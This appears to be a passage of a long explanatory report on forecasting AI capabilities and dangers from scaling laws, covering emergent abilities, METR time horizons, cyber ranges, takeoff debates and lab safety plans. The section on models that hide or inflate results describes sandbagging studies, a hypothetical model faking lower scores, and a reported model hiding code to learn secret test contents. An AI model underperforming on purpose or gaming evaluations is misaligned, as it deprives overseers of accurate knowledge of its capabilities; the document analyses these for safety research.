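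| CommonsenseQA | 8.8 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

HellaSwag is almost completely predictable here, while on BoolQ even the best method is only slightly better than guessing the average. Hu and colleagues also tried one version of the network that was given no losses and another that was given only the average loss. The version without losses did better on eight of the ten tests they report separately. This suggests the average loss, the intermediate step in the two-step method, leaves out much of the information needed for a forecast.

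The network also worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters, although it was trained on data from models with at most a billion. But it needed data from the beginning of each new run. A developer can use it to predict how a run will probably end and decide whether to stop it, but not to predict what a model ten times larger would do.

Most of these trials also tested models straight after next-token training, but the models people use have had much more training since. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied about 7,000 models, most of which had received this later training. For each amount of compute used in next-token training, they estimated the score that only the top 2 per cent of models would beat. They then checked whether these estimates still held for models released in the following months.

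On four of six tests, including graduate-level science questions, the share of new models below the ceiling stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. In mathematics the ceiling kept rising, so developers were getting better results from the same initial training compute. Models trained only to predict the next token were already near the ceiling on a broad knowledge test but far below it in mathematics and at following instructions. A forecast based on this first stage of training would therefore miss much of the eventual gain in those two areas.

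The four stable results are weaker evidence than they seem. Across all six tests, a flat ceiling that did not depend on compute was off by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the curve. Zhang and colleagues also compared only models within the range of compute they had already seen, so they did not test forecasts for larger models. They warn that a new kind of training could raise the ceiling without more compute.

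Something like this may have happened with ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up, and the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported 79 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

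Plotted against time, this looks even more sudden than the jumps of 2022. But the March and November models differed in training methods as well as scale, and the scores don't separate the effects of the two. The test's set-up also mattered. Astra scored 100 per cent with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, nearly 30 points more than with the standard one.

To find out whether scale alone would have produced a jump, a developer would have to train models of several sizes with the November methods and test them all the same way. Someone extrapolating in March had only near-zero scores from models trained differently.

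## Whether dangerous capabilities arrive smoothly

Researchers have mostly tested their forecasts on arithmetic, exam questions and short programs, because good tests for these already exist. Safety teams want the same kind of forecast for breaking into networks, helping to make a pathogen or deceiving an overseer. The scaling laws seem somewhat reassuring because loss falls smoothly as compute grows. On this reasoning, abilities should also improve smoothly, and danger should build up slowly enough for developers to notice and respond.

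That argument depends on five assumptions that people rarely state:

- The dangerous ability improves as loss falls.
- Developers test models that are close enough together in compute to show the improvement.
- The tests bring out what a model can do.
- The model does not hide what it can do.
- Harm grows in proportion to ability.

A developer could be taken by surprise if even one of them is wrong, however smooth the loss curve is.

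### Two experiments on harm

Ganguli and colleagues measured how toxic (rude, disrespectful or unreasonable) the text from Anthropic's models was. Toxicity rose smoothly with model size, and DeepMind had seen a very similar trend in its own models. A developer could probably have forecast this rise from a few small models, but only by measuring toxicity directly. Someone who assumed that falling loss meant improvement in every respect would have wrongly expected toxicity to fall.

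Their other experiment tested whether models could predict reoffending, using records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The records show whether each person reoffended within two years and include a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program for assessing defendants. The researchers described a defendant in a short prompt, gave the model a few worked examples, and asked whether the person would reoffend. Accuracy increased with model size. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for COMPAS.

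The model's mistakes were also racially biased. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending 1.92 times as often for Black defendants as for white defendants. The largest language model's ratio was 1.5 when the prompt left out race and 2.21 when it included race, though it made these errors less often than COMPAS for both groups. The ratio rose smoothly with model size above about 12 billion parameters.

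Ganguli and colleagues thought that nobody should use a language model to predict reoffending, and they warned that the COMPAS records contain many errors and biases. They chose the task because it was plainly objectionable. Nobody had designed the models for it, and without this experiment nobody would have known that they could do it nearly as well as a commercial product.

The paper is best known for warning that abilities can appear abruptly, but both of its experiments on harm produced fairly smooth curves. In these two cases, at least, the results support the assumption that harmful abilities improve along with general ability.

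The link between loss and capabilities has weakened since 2022, however. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A scaling law fitted to next-token loss leaves out the effects of this later training. Skill at breaking into computers probably depends heavily on skill at coding, so a lab that tracked only the loss could miss much of a model's hacking ability.

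### Model spacing and warning time

Suppose a model's success rate at some harmful task rises from 10 to 90 per cent over a tenfold increase in compute, following an S-shaped curve. A lab that doubled its compute with each new model would see this:

| Compute, relative to the first model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 8 | 85% |
| 16 | 96% |

The ability would take three or four releases to go from rare to reliable. A lab that used ten times as much compute for each new model would see it go from 10 per cent to 90 in one release. If its models fell at other points on the same curve, it might see 1 per cent, then 50, then 99. Whether Google DeepMind's continuity premise holds therefore depends partly on how much the developer increases compute between releases.

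Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 17 months and a doubling about five. The lab with closely spaced models would have roughly ten months between the model that succeeds 29 per cent of the time and the one that succeeds 85 per cent. If better methods also made each unit of compute three times as effective every year, the lab would have about six months. That is probably long enough to train a filter, but not for every hospital to replace its old software.

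Testing partly trained copies of a model lets developers check its capabilities at smaller increases in compute, but gives them little extra time to act. A copy saved halfway through a training run has used roughly half the compute of the finished model, but it might be saved only a few weeks before training ends.

AI may already be shortening the time developers have to respond to a new ability. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, had unusual access to Anthropic in 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up research there. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check this properly because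 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. If the estimate is right, developers have about half as long to respond as they would have had two years ago, even if the curve of capability against compute has the same shape.

Everyone outside the leading labs has a different deadline, the release of a comparable model that anyone can download and modify. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A company that learns of a new hacking ability from a closed model's test results may therefore have less than six months before attackers can run a similar model without safeguards.

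### Abilities that testers missed

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research when it built GPT-3, and later co-founded Anthropic. Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* quotes a news report in which Amodei recalled that, during training, the team found abilities it had not expected, such as speaking Italian and writing Python. The team learned only after the release, from a user's tweet, that GPT-3 could also build websites in JavaScript. Amodei said a developer has to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do, and worried that a lab could make a model that was very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

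None of these abilities was hard to test for. A few minutes with the right prompt would have revealed the ability to write JavaScript, but nobody had tried it. By 2026 every leading lab knows to test for cyberattacks, so labs are unlikely to repeat that oversight. They could still miss harmful uses that nobody has thought of, as with predicting reoffending.

Testers can also fail to elicit an ability even when they are looking for it. In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (2022), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues took 23 tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater, and had models write out their reasoning before answering. One task, Web of Lies, gives a chain of statements about who lies and asks whether a particular person is telling the truth. With ordinary prompts, PaLM scored about 50 per cent at every size, the same as guessing.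 With written reasoning, the score rose from about 45 per cent for the smallest PaLM to nearly 100 for the largest.

A developer who had seen only the first set of results would have concluded that scale did nothing for this task, and might have released the largest model on that basis. Better prompting, with no further training, then revealed an ability that improved quite smoothly with size. That is encouraging for forecasters, but it should worry anyone responsible for a model already in use, because a new prompt can quickly improve every copy of it.

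Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but failing shows only that one group of testers did not bring it out with the methods they had. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70 or 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the set-up, which suggests that the choice of method can still make a large difference.

### Models that hide or inflate their results

All this assumes that the model performs as well as it can. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did so while maintaining their scores on harmless ones. This shows that models of that period could underperform selectively when told to, but not that they would do so unprompted.

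A model that hid its abilities would distort the curve. Suppose three successive models could do a harmful task 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the time, but the third pretended to be incapable. Testers might see scores of 30, 60 and 5, and the sudden fall ought to worry them. A more skilful deceiver might score 65, so that the curve appeared to level off. To do this, a model would have to recognise that it was being tested, have some reason to hide its ability, and judge what score would seem normal. GPT-3 could not plausibly have done any of that, so in 2020 it was safe to assume that models were not holding back. That assumption becomes less safe as models improve, and it is most likely to fail for the models whose dangerous abilities matter most.

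The best-documented problem so far is the opposite one, in which models cheat to get a higher score. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tried to measure it on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. On one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. On another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and counted these attempts.

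Getting round the test environment is a form of hacking, so scoring such a run as a failure could hide a skill that a safety team badly wants to know about. Cheating normally makes a model look more capable than it is, but a safety team might regard that as the safer kind of error.

### When harm does not grow in proportion to ability

An attacker who can try again for almost nothing needs to succeed only once. If a model's attacks work one time in a thousand, a hundred independent attempts have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success. At one in a hundred the chance is 63 per cent, and at one in twenty it is over 99 per cent. Nearly all of this increase comes while the model still fails at least 95 per cent of the time, so testers who waited for a high success rate would recognise the danger far too late.

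Other harms depend on succeeding on the first attempt. A failed intrusion may alert the defenders, and a failed laboratory procedure can waste months of work and scarce materials. A model that succeeds one time in twenty is of little use for causing such harms, and most of the danger comes when it becomes reliable.

Harm also depends on what people can already do without the model. A system that writes worse malicious software than an attacker could buy adds almost no danger, even if it improves greatly each year. Once it becomes slightly better or cheaper than the alternative, many people may switch to it at once. The number of attacks would then jump after staying flat, even though the system's ability had grown steadily. The assumption that harm grows in proportion to ability seems the weakest of the five, and better forecasts of test scores would not make it more accurate.

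### The arguments over takeoff

The researchers who disagreed most sharply about takeoff relied more on economics and evolution than on test scores. In written conversations published in late 2021, Christiano argued that someone will build an AI that is moderately good at something valuable before anyone builds one that is extremely good at it, because the moderately good one will already make money. He expected competition to produce these intermediate systems, so people would see powerful AI approaching.

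Yudkowsky's main counterexample was human evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and similar in its basic design, but humans have walked on the moon and chimpanzees don't have even a rudimentary space programme. If AI has a comparable threshold, its economic effects before that point might give little idea of what happens after it. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to develop technology, whereas AI developers constantly select for usefulness and would exploit any partial version of a useful ability they found.

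Christiano's argument therefore applies best to abilities that are useful even in weak form. Hacking is clearly one, since a program that finds a few bugs helps defenders as well as attackers, so there is good reason to expect a visible series of improving hacking programs. The argument is much less reassuring about models deceiving their overseers, because nobody wants to buy a model that is moderately good at that. The skill might still develop gradually as a by-product of other skills, but competition would not ensure that anyone noticed.

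Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a near-term prediction they disagreed on, but eventually compared odds on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this about 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at least 16. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two. It is also better evidence about how fast capabilities improve than about how smoothly, since a DeepMind system had missed gold by one point the year before.

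Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, took a position between them. His series of blog posts from early 2022, *More Is Different for AI*, took its title from Anderson's essay on physics. In one of his examples, a smooth change in one quantity completely changes the outcome. Uranium produces a chain reaction only when enough of it is packed together. If each generation of neutrons is 1 per cent smaller than the one before, almost none are left after a thousand generations, but if each is 1 per cent larger, there are about 21,000 times as many as at the start.

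Steinhardt concluded that engineers who rely only on current trends will miss new kinds of failure, and that they should take thought experiments about advanced AI more seriously than most of them did. But he also argued that findings about existing models often carry over surprisingly far to larger ones. Using both thought experiments and findings from existing models seems sensible, though a lab still wouldn't know which of its current findings won't hold for larger models.

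Nate Soares, then the executive director of MIRI, made a more pessimistic argument in July 2022. Soares expected that at some point some AI would begin to generalise well far outside its training, and so become highly skilled in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific practice in each. Soares also expected that its good behaviour would not generalise in the same way, and called this the "sharp left turn". The analogy is again with evolution, which shaped humans to have children, but humans gained many abilities that their ancestors lacked and used them to invent contraception.

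A lab could forecast every ability correctly and still find that safety training that worked on weaker models failed on a stronger one, so Soares's argument is not mainly about the shape of a capability curve. A smooth curve would still help, because the lab would have more intermediate models in which to see the failure begin. The argument is most worrying if the failure appears only once a model is capable enough to do serious damage. The analogy with evolution makes that conceivable but does little to show how likely it is.

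### Log-likelihood as an early warning

Later in 2022, alignment researchers debated whether anyone could predict a "sharp left turn". The optimists pointed to BIG-bench tasks on which scores jumped while the log-likelihood of the correct answer improved smoothly. They suggested measuring deception or power-seeking in the same way. A developer would write examples of the behaviour and check whether larger models gave them steadily higher probability, long before any model produced them unprompted. The optimists did not expect this method to show when a behaviour would appear. A rising trend would be a reason for concern, and a sudden reversal after a rise might mean that a model had started to hide something.

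On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei described the same pattern in arithmetic. A model's accuracy on sums jumps suddenly, he said, but the probability it gives to the right answer climbs well beforehand, from one in a million to one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. Testers would need about a million samples to see a one-in-a-million answer, but they can read the probability of a known answer directly from the model.

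One objection to the proposal was that its supporters had shown smooth log-likelihood curves only for tasks where scores eventually jumped. Nobody had presented a comparison with tasks where scores stayed flat. If those tasks had equally smooth curves, a smooth curve would not help anyone tell the two kinds of task apart.

Larger models give higher probability to almost any coherent text, so the log-likelihood of a deceptive reply might rise only because the reply is good English. Testers would have to track the difference in log-likelihood between the deceptive reply and an honest one of similar length and quality, as with the right and wrong options on multiple-choice tests.

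A more basic difficulty is that log-likelihood can only be computed for a particular text. This suits arithmetic, where a sum has one right answer, but a successful break-in could take thousands of forms. A model might be close to managing one while giving almost no probability to the testers' example. The example might also be worded in a way no capable model would use.

The critics also pointed to induction heads as proof that a network can change abruptly inside while its overall loss stays smooth. Defenders of the proposal answered that this did not apply to the BIG-bench tasks, where the same questions produced both smooth log-likelihoods and scores that jumped. They guessed that deception would emerge more gradually than arithmetic, because it combines many skills and a sum of many parts tends to be smooth. They granted that developers could still be surprised, most likely because those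 developers had not known what to measure.

The supporters proposed settling the matter fairly by hiding the large models' scores and having people predict them from the small models' scores. Researchers have since run such trials for arithmetic and exam questions, with considerable success where weaker models show some sign of the skill. Deception is harder to test this way because there is no agreed list of right answers. The method therefore works best for narrow skills with checkable answers, and is least proven for behaviours such as deception, which prompted the proposal.

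### Time horizons on software tasks

METR has the longest record of an AI ability with some bearing on danger, the ability to carry out long pieces of work alone. An AI would need this to do much damage without human help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures it with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates how long each task would take a human expert, often by paying people to do it, and fits an S-shaped curve to each AI's success rate against that time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

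The horizon has grown steadily. METR (2026) reports that in its original data, from 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. Progress has since sped up, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days for the period since 2023.

The trend is smooth partly because the horizon combines many tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The average changes gradually even if a model goes from always failing to always succeeding on particular tasks, and one of those tasks might be dangerous.

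The trend has also held up fairly well under scrutiny. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times, including those for tasks that no human had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

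Equal multiples of human time do not always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly all equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Within the 2-to-30-minute range, a small gain in ability would produce a large rise in the horizon, so this choice of scale can also exaggerate a jump.

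Forecasters have misjudged even this steady trend. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, with a horizon of about five hours, and added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview 20 weeks later. Over that period, the seven-month trend would have raised the horizon to about 8 hours, and the faster recent trend to about 11. Metavert lists the early Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The estimates are rough, and the upper bound for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central figure, so the newer model may not have been ahead of the faster trend. But a lab that had planned around the seven-month trend would have had much less time than it expected.

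METR cannot say how far the model exceeded 16 hours, because it considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks. It had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. METR's update of November 2026 added much longer tasks. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

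### AI research

The November update also included a test of whether models could do parts of AI research that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and had its own researchers grade the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, but the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, were graded "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier had been clearly below it. This looks like gradual progress, but two rough grades a year apart are not enough to show when models will be well above the bar.

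OpenAI has measured its agents on the work its own researchers give them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), in October the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 per cent in March. If the odds of success kept growing at the same rate, the figure would reach about 71 per cent the following May. This rise is fast, but gradual enough that a lab measuring every month would see it happening.

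The average combines very different results. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a 79 per cent success rate for monitoring training runs, while the agents failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. The mix of tasks may also have changed. The figures understate the progress if researchers gave the agents harder work as they came to trust them, but overstate it if researchers learned which tasks the agents were good at and assigned more of those.

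In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses these data to argue that forecasters have greatly overestimated what AI can do in real work. An extrapolation linked to METR's chart gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 per cent success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's internal data.

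The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. The 26.7 hours comes from converting scores on a different index, not from METR's measurements, and Naam acknowledges the objection that some real assignments may be impossible. If a quarter of the tasks had no solution, no model could reach an 80 per cent success rate at any task length. Still, a large difference between tidy tests and everyday work seems real, and METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks. A safety team that forecasts from test scores may therefore predict too early a date for harms that require messy work, though this may apply less to hacking, which often has a clear, checkable goal.

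### Biology and cyberattacks

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that AI models had overtaken people with PhDs at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. It also found that novices with a model were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as novices with only the internet. Models now give much better advice, but the number of people who could make a dangerous virus may not have grown as much, because that also takes equipment, materials and practical skill.

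In the same report, models improved steadily at cybersecurity. They completed about half of its apprentice-level tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024, and the length of task they could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months.

AISI's most demanding tests, called cyber ranges, have produced much more abrupt results. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model must break into by itself. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

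AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed. They found routes that its designers had not planned. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested in June, never solved it. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models could do, not what an ordinary user could get from them. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) also calls the advance a step change in its title.

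The two kinds of result are compatible. A range is a long chain of actions, and a model that can't get past one of them fails the whole test, so steady improvement on shorter tasks could produce this leap. The models also differed in more than compute, and with no model between them, we can't tell whether the success rate passed through 20 or 50 per cent. Nobody could have predicted from GPT-5.6 Sol's lack of complete solutions that a model released within months would succeed every time. Counting how far each attempt got would give testers a better chance of predicting the next leap.

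## How labs used the evidence in their plans

By 2022, labs had used the smooth loss curve to plan their spending, and had drawn on both the curve and the sudden abilities to explain how they meant to make AI safe. They did this before researchers had worked out how loss, abilities and dangers are connected.

### Scaling laws as an investment tool

Ganguli and colleagues listed five ways in which developers use scaling laws:

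- They estimate the lowest loss that a fixed compute budget can buy, and so what a large model will cost.
- They judge whether scale alone might bring out an ability that small models lack.
- They check whether an improvement such as a new network design still matters in large models. If it doesn't, staff can spend their time on scaling instead.
- They look for faults. If a larger model does no better than a smaller one, there may be something wrong with the data, the hardware or the numerical precision.
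- They compare models of different sizes. A new method might be worth as much as making the model 10 per cent larger, and the developer can then choose between the two.

Most of these uses need only a forecast of loss, which labs can make fairly well. Under the 2020 equation, giving a model 10 per cent more parameters lowers its loss by about 0.7 per cent, so a method that lowers loss by 1 per cent helps more. Judging whether scale will produce a new ability is much harder, because it requires predicting particular skills from loss, which is less reliable.

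The cost estimates soon went out of date. In February 2022, Ganguli and colleagues wrote that scaling laws accurately predict the right proportions of model size, data and compute. A month later, DeepMind's Chinchilla results implied that a lab could match Gopher's loss with about half the compute. This would have been good news for an investor who had relied on the old curve, but a safety team that had used it to estimate when rivals could reach a given loss would have had less time than it thought.

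Ganguli and colleagues wrote that developers can calculate the return on a model if something of economic value improves smoothly as the loss falls. They thought many products, such as search engines, meet this condition because their revenue depends on average performance. Such a project is easier to justify to a finance department than speculative research, which has open-ended costs and an uncertain return.

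### A forecast that advised against spending

In the film-rating experiment, the researchers used MovieLens, a collection of a million ratings from 1 to 5 that about 6,000 people gave to about 4,000 films. They told a language model a person's age, gender, occupation and earlier ratings, and recorded the probability it assigned to each of the five possible ratings for another film. They took the average of the five ratings, weighted by those probabilities, as the model's prediction.

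Guessing film ratings at random gives a typical error of 1.91, and predicting that everyone will give a film its average rating gives 0.98. The largest model's error was 0.94, only slightly better. If the trend across model sizes had continued, matching the best specialised system would have taken a model with 800 trillion parameters.

That is about 4,600 times the size of GPT-3, which cost an estimated several million dollars to train. At the same price per operation, training the larger model would have cost more than ten billion dollars even with the same amount of text, and thousands of times more if the text grew in proportion to the model's size. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that nobody was likely to use language models commercially in this way for several years, and that it might not be worth the cost even then.

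The 800 trillion figure is very uncertain. It is about 15,000 times the size of the largest model in the experiment, and if the trend beyond that model were 10 per cent steeper or shallower, the estimate would be roughly 300 trillion or 2,400 trillion. The advice would be the same in either case, but it applied only to this way of using a model. Giving the model examples from several other users made its predictions far worse, and the researchers noted that a model fine-tuned for the task might have justified the expense.

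So a company can use a scaling law to decide that a model isn't worth the money. But Ganguli and colleagues chose the task as an illustration, and no lab was about to train an 800-trillion-parameter model to rate films. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often labs made such calculations before real training runs, or whether a discouraging result ever stopped one.

### The models that followed GPT-3

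About a year after GPT-3, similar models began to appear in quick succession. Ganguli and colleagues counted models with 100 billion to 530 billion parameters from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia (working together), AI21 Labs in Israel, Naver in South Korea, and Baidu, Huawei and Inspur in China. They inferred that companies had strong economic reasons to build such models and wanted the prestige of announcing them. A prominent model helps a company recruit researchers and sell its other services, and some governments see one as a matter of national pride.

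It is hard to say how much the scaling laws influenced these plans. GPT-3 had already shown what a model of its size could do, so a company could expect similar results from a similar-sized model without consulting the scaling laws. The largest of the new models had only about three times GPT-3's parameters, which looks more like copying a proven result than relying on the laws' predictions, though cost and hardware also limited what companies could attempt.

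The evidence about GPT-3's origins is better, but much of it is recollection. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that several of the company's founders developed scaling laws in 2019 and then led the work on GPT-3, "justified in part by these results". Jared Kaplan told the US Senate about the discovery of the scaling laws in almost the same words, so the two statements hardly count as separate evidence. The account is plausible, since all ten people who wrote the scaling-law paper worked on GPT-3. GPT-3 was also a very large model trained on relatively little text, as the paper advised.

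Anthropic adds that the team also wanted AI that could read and write because such systems would make it easier to experiment with teaching human values to a machine. Amodei had said something very similar to a journalist in 2019, which makes it less likely that the team's motives were improved in hindsight.

### Training large models in order to study them

Askell, Bai and colleagues set out Anthropic's safety strategy at the time in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They defined an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. They argued that researchers who can work on a problem directly need a good reason not to. In their view, researchers used to have one because there was no capable general-purpose AI to work on, but large language models had changed that.

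One of their experiments supports the case for using large models. They gave each model a long prompt containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant behaved well. The prompt made models choose better responses, and larger models benefited more. It also made small models worse at other tasks, apparently by confusing them, while large models did about as well with the prompt as without it. A lab that had tested only small models might have concluded that making a model behave well makes it less capable.

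Askell and colleagues also answered researchers who thought that aligning extremely capable AI would differ in kind from aligning the models of 2021. They shared the concern, but thought the best way to prepare was to align current models first, then study how the results changed with scale and try hard to break them. If labs kept failing even at this, they could use the failures to identify the hardest problems and to argue persuasively for "more cautious norms around scaling up and deploying models".

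By March 2023 Anthropic was going further, arguing that safety researchers need to work with the most capable models because large models are "qualitatively different from smaller models (including sudden, unpredictable changes)". It said that some dangers may arise only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods, such as having two AIs debate a question so that a person can judge the answer, work only on large models. It also expected that if future models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could produce compelling evidence of the danger.

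This argument holds only if models change a lot over a thousandfold increase in compute but modestly over a fourfold one. If they changed little even over the larger increase, researchers could do the work cheaply on small models. If they changed a great deal from each model to the next, what a lab learned from its current model would be of little use for the one after. Both conditions may well hold, but evidence of sudden changes supports only the first and makes the second less likely.

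In the same document, Anthropic estimated that the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came mostly from about 250 times as much compute, and that the best models of 2023 had used 50 times as much as GPT-3. It expected roughly a further thousandfold increase within five years. That is growth of about four times a year, a little below Epoch AI's later estimate of five. Many staff felt that such an increase could produce human-level performance on most tasks, and the company put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Anthropic said that the step from compute to ability relied on intuition, and that most of its internal disagreement was about that intuition.

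### OpenAI's plan to have AI do the research

In *Our approach to alignment research*, published in August 2022, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out OpenAI's plan to train models with human feedback, then train models to help people judge work that is too hard for them to check alone, and finally train models to do alignment research. They did not know of any method that would keep working however capable AI became, and aimed to build a system good enough to help find one.

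Results for the early stages of these plans were encouraging. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a small model trained with human feedback, to those of much larger models, and the human-feedback training used less than 2 per cent of the compute that had gone into GPT-3. People checking summaries found 50 per cent more flaws when another model critiqued the summaries for them.

OpenAI stated the assumption behind the plan, which was that it expected the transition from current systems to AGI to be "somewhat continuous". If there were major discontinuities, it said, most lessons from models like InstructGPT might not be directly useful. It also warned that the least capable model that could help much with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless alignment had been solved first, a risk that would remain even if progress were smooth.

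### Scaling steadily or holding back

People who accepted the same evidence could therefore reach opposite conclusions. OpenAI and Anthropic concluded that labs should build more capable models step by step and learn from each. Pessimists such as Soares thought the decisive failures would come only when AI became much more capable, so years of success with weaker models would offer little reassurance. They thought labs should stop or slow down until researchers better understood what they were building.

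A lab that scales up when it shouldn't might cause irreversible harm, which is worse than losing time, money and perhaps its lead by holding back unnecessarily. But if the important problems can't be seen in existing models, it isn't obvious what researchers would learn from those models while holding back.

Labs could reduce the disagreement by spacing their models more closely, which would also give them a similar model to compare each new one with. In practice the early steps were enormous. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with 250 times the compute of its previous flagship model, and a jump that large is not gradual scaling, even if the lab trains smaller versions along the way.

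In 2023, Anthropic planned for three cases, in which making advanced AI safe turned out to be easy, difficult or practically impossible. In the impossible case, it would gather evidence that safety methods don't work and call on the world to halt development. Anthropic warned that this case might look just like the easy one until very powerful systems exist, and that signs of it might be sudden and hard to spot. Good behavior in every test would therefore be weak evidence for either case. Anthropic hoped that researchers could eventually tell the cases apart by examining a network's internal workings.

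### Whether predictable returns speed up a race

A reliable scaling curve gives every company with enough money reason to expect that spending more will produce a better model. Ganguli and colleagues raised this concern themselves, predicting that over the next few years more developers would build ever-larger models and have strong reasons to release them despite the potential for harm. Safety-minded labs that publish the curve and then show that it holds may hasten the outcome they fear.

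OpenAI's plan had a version of the same problem, since an AI that can do alignment research can probably also do the research that makes AI more capable. In a March 2022 essay, Leike conceded it was plausible that a system very close in design to a useful alignment researcher would speed up AI progress more than it sped up alignment. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes the essay and describes his response to the problem as confusing.

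Anthropic replied partly by pointing to its own restraint. It said that it generally does not publish research that makes models more capable, and that it used the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research before offering it to the public. These measures probably limited how much Anthropic helped its rivals, at least for a while. But the scaling laws were already public, because several of Anthropic's founders had published them while at OpenAI.

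Its other reply was that holding back has risks too, because if the most careful labs work only with models far behind the best, their research may come too late or concern the wrong systems. In 2026 Anthropic put the point more strongly, saying that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

This argument is reasonable for any single lab, but every lab can truthfully say that its own pause would change little, and together they still produce the race. The argument also assumes that rivals would move at the same speed whatever the lab did, which the objection disputes. Nobody has good evidence about how fast the field would have moved if the scaling laws had stayed private or GPT-3 had come a few years later.

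### What became of the 2022 proposals

Ganguli and colleagues asked governments to give academics access to enough compute to study large models, and asked developers to experiment with new forms of oversight. They also wanted better ways to find out what a model can do, but they did not propose that labs stop scaling.

Their suggestion for academia has dated the most. They pointed out that a frontier model cost between one and ten million dollars, far less than the $5 billion Large Hadron Collider. But the compute in a frontier training run grows fivefold a year by Epoch AI's estimate, or more than 600-fold in four years, and chips have not become cheaper nearly as fast.

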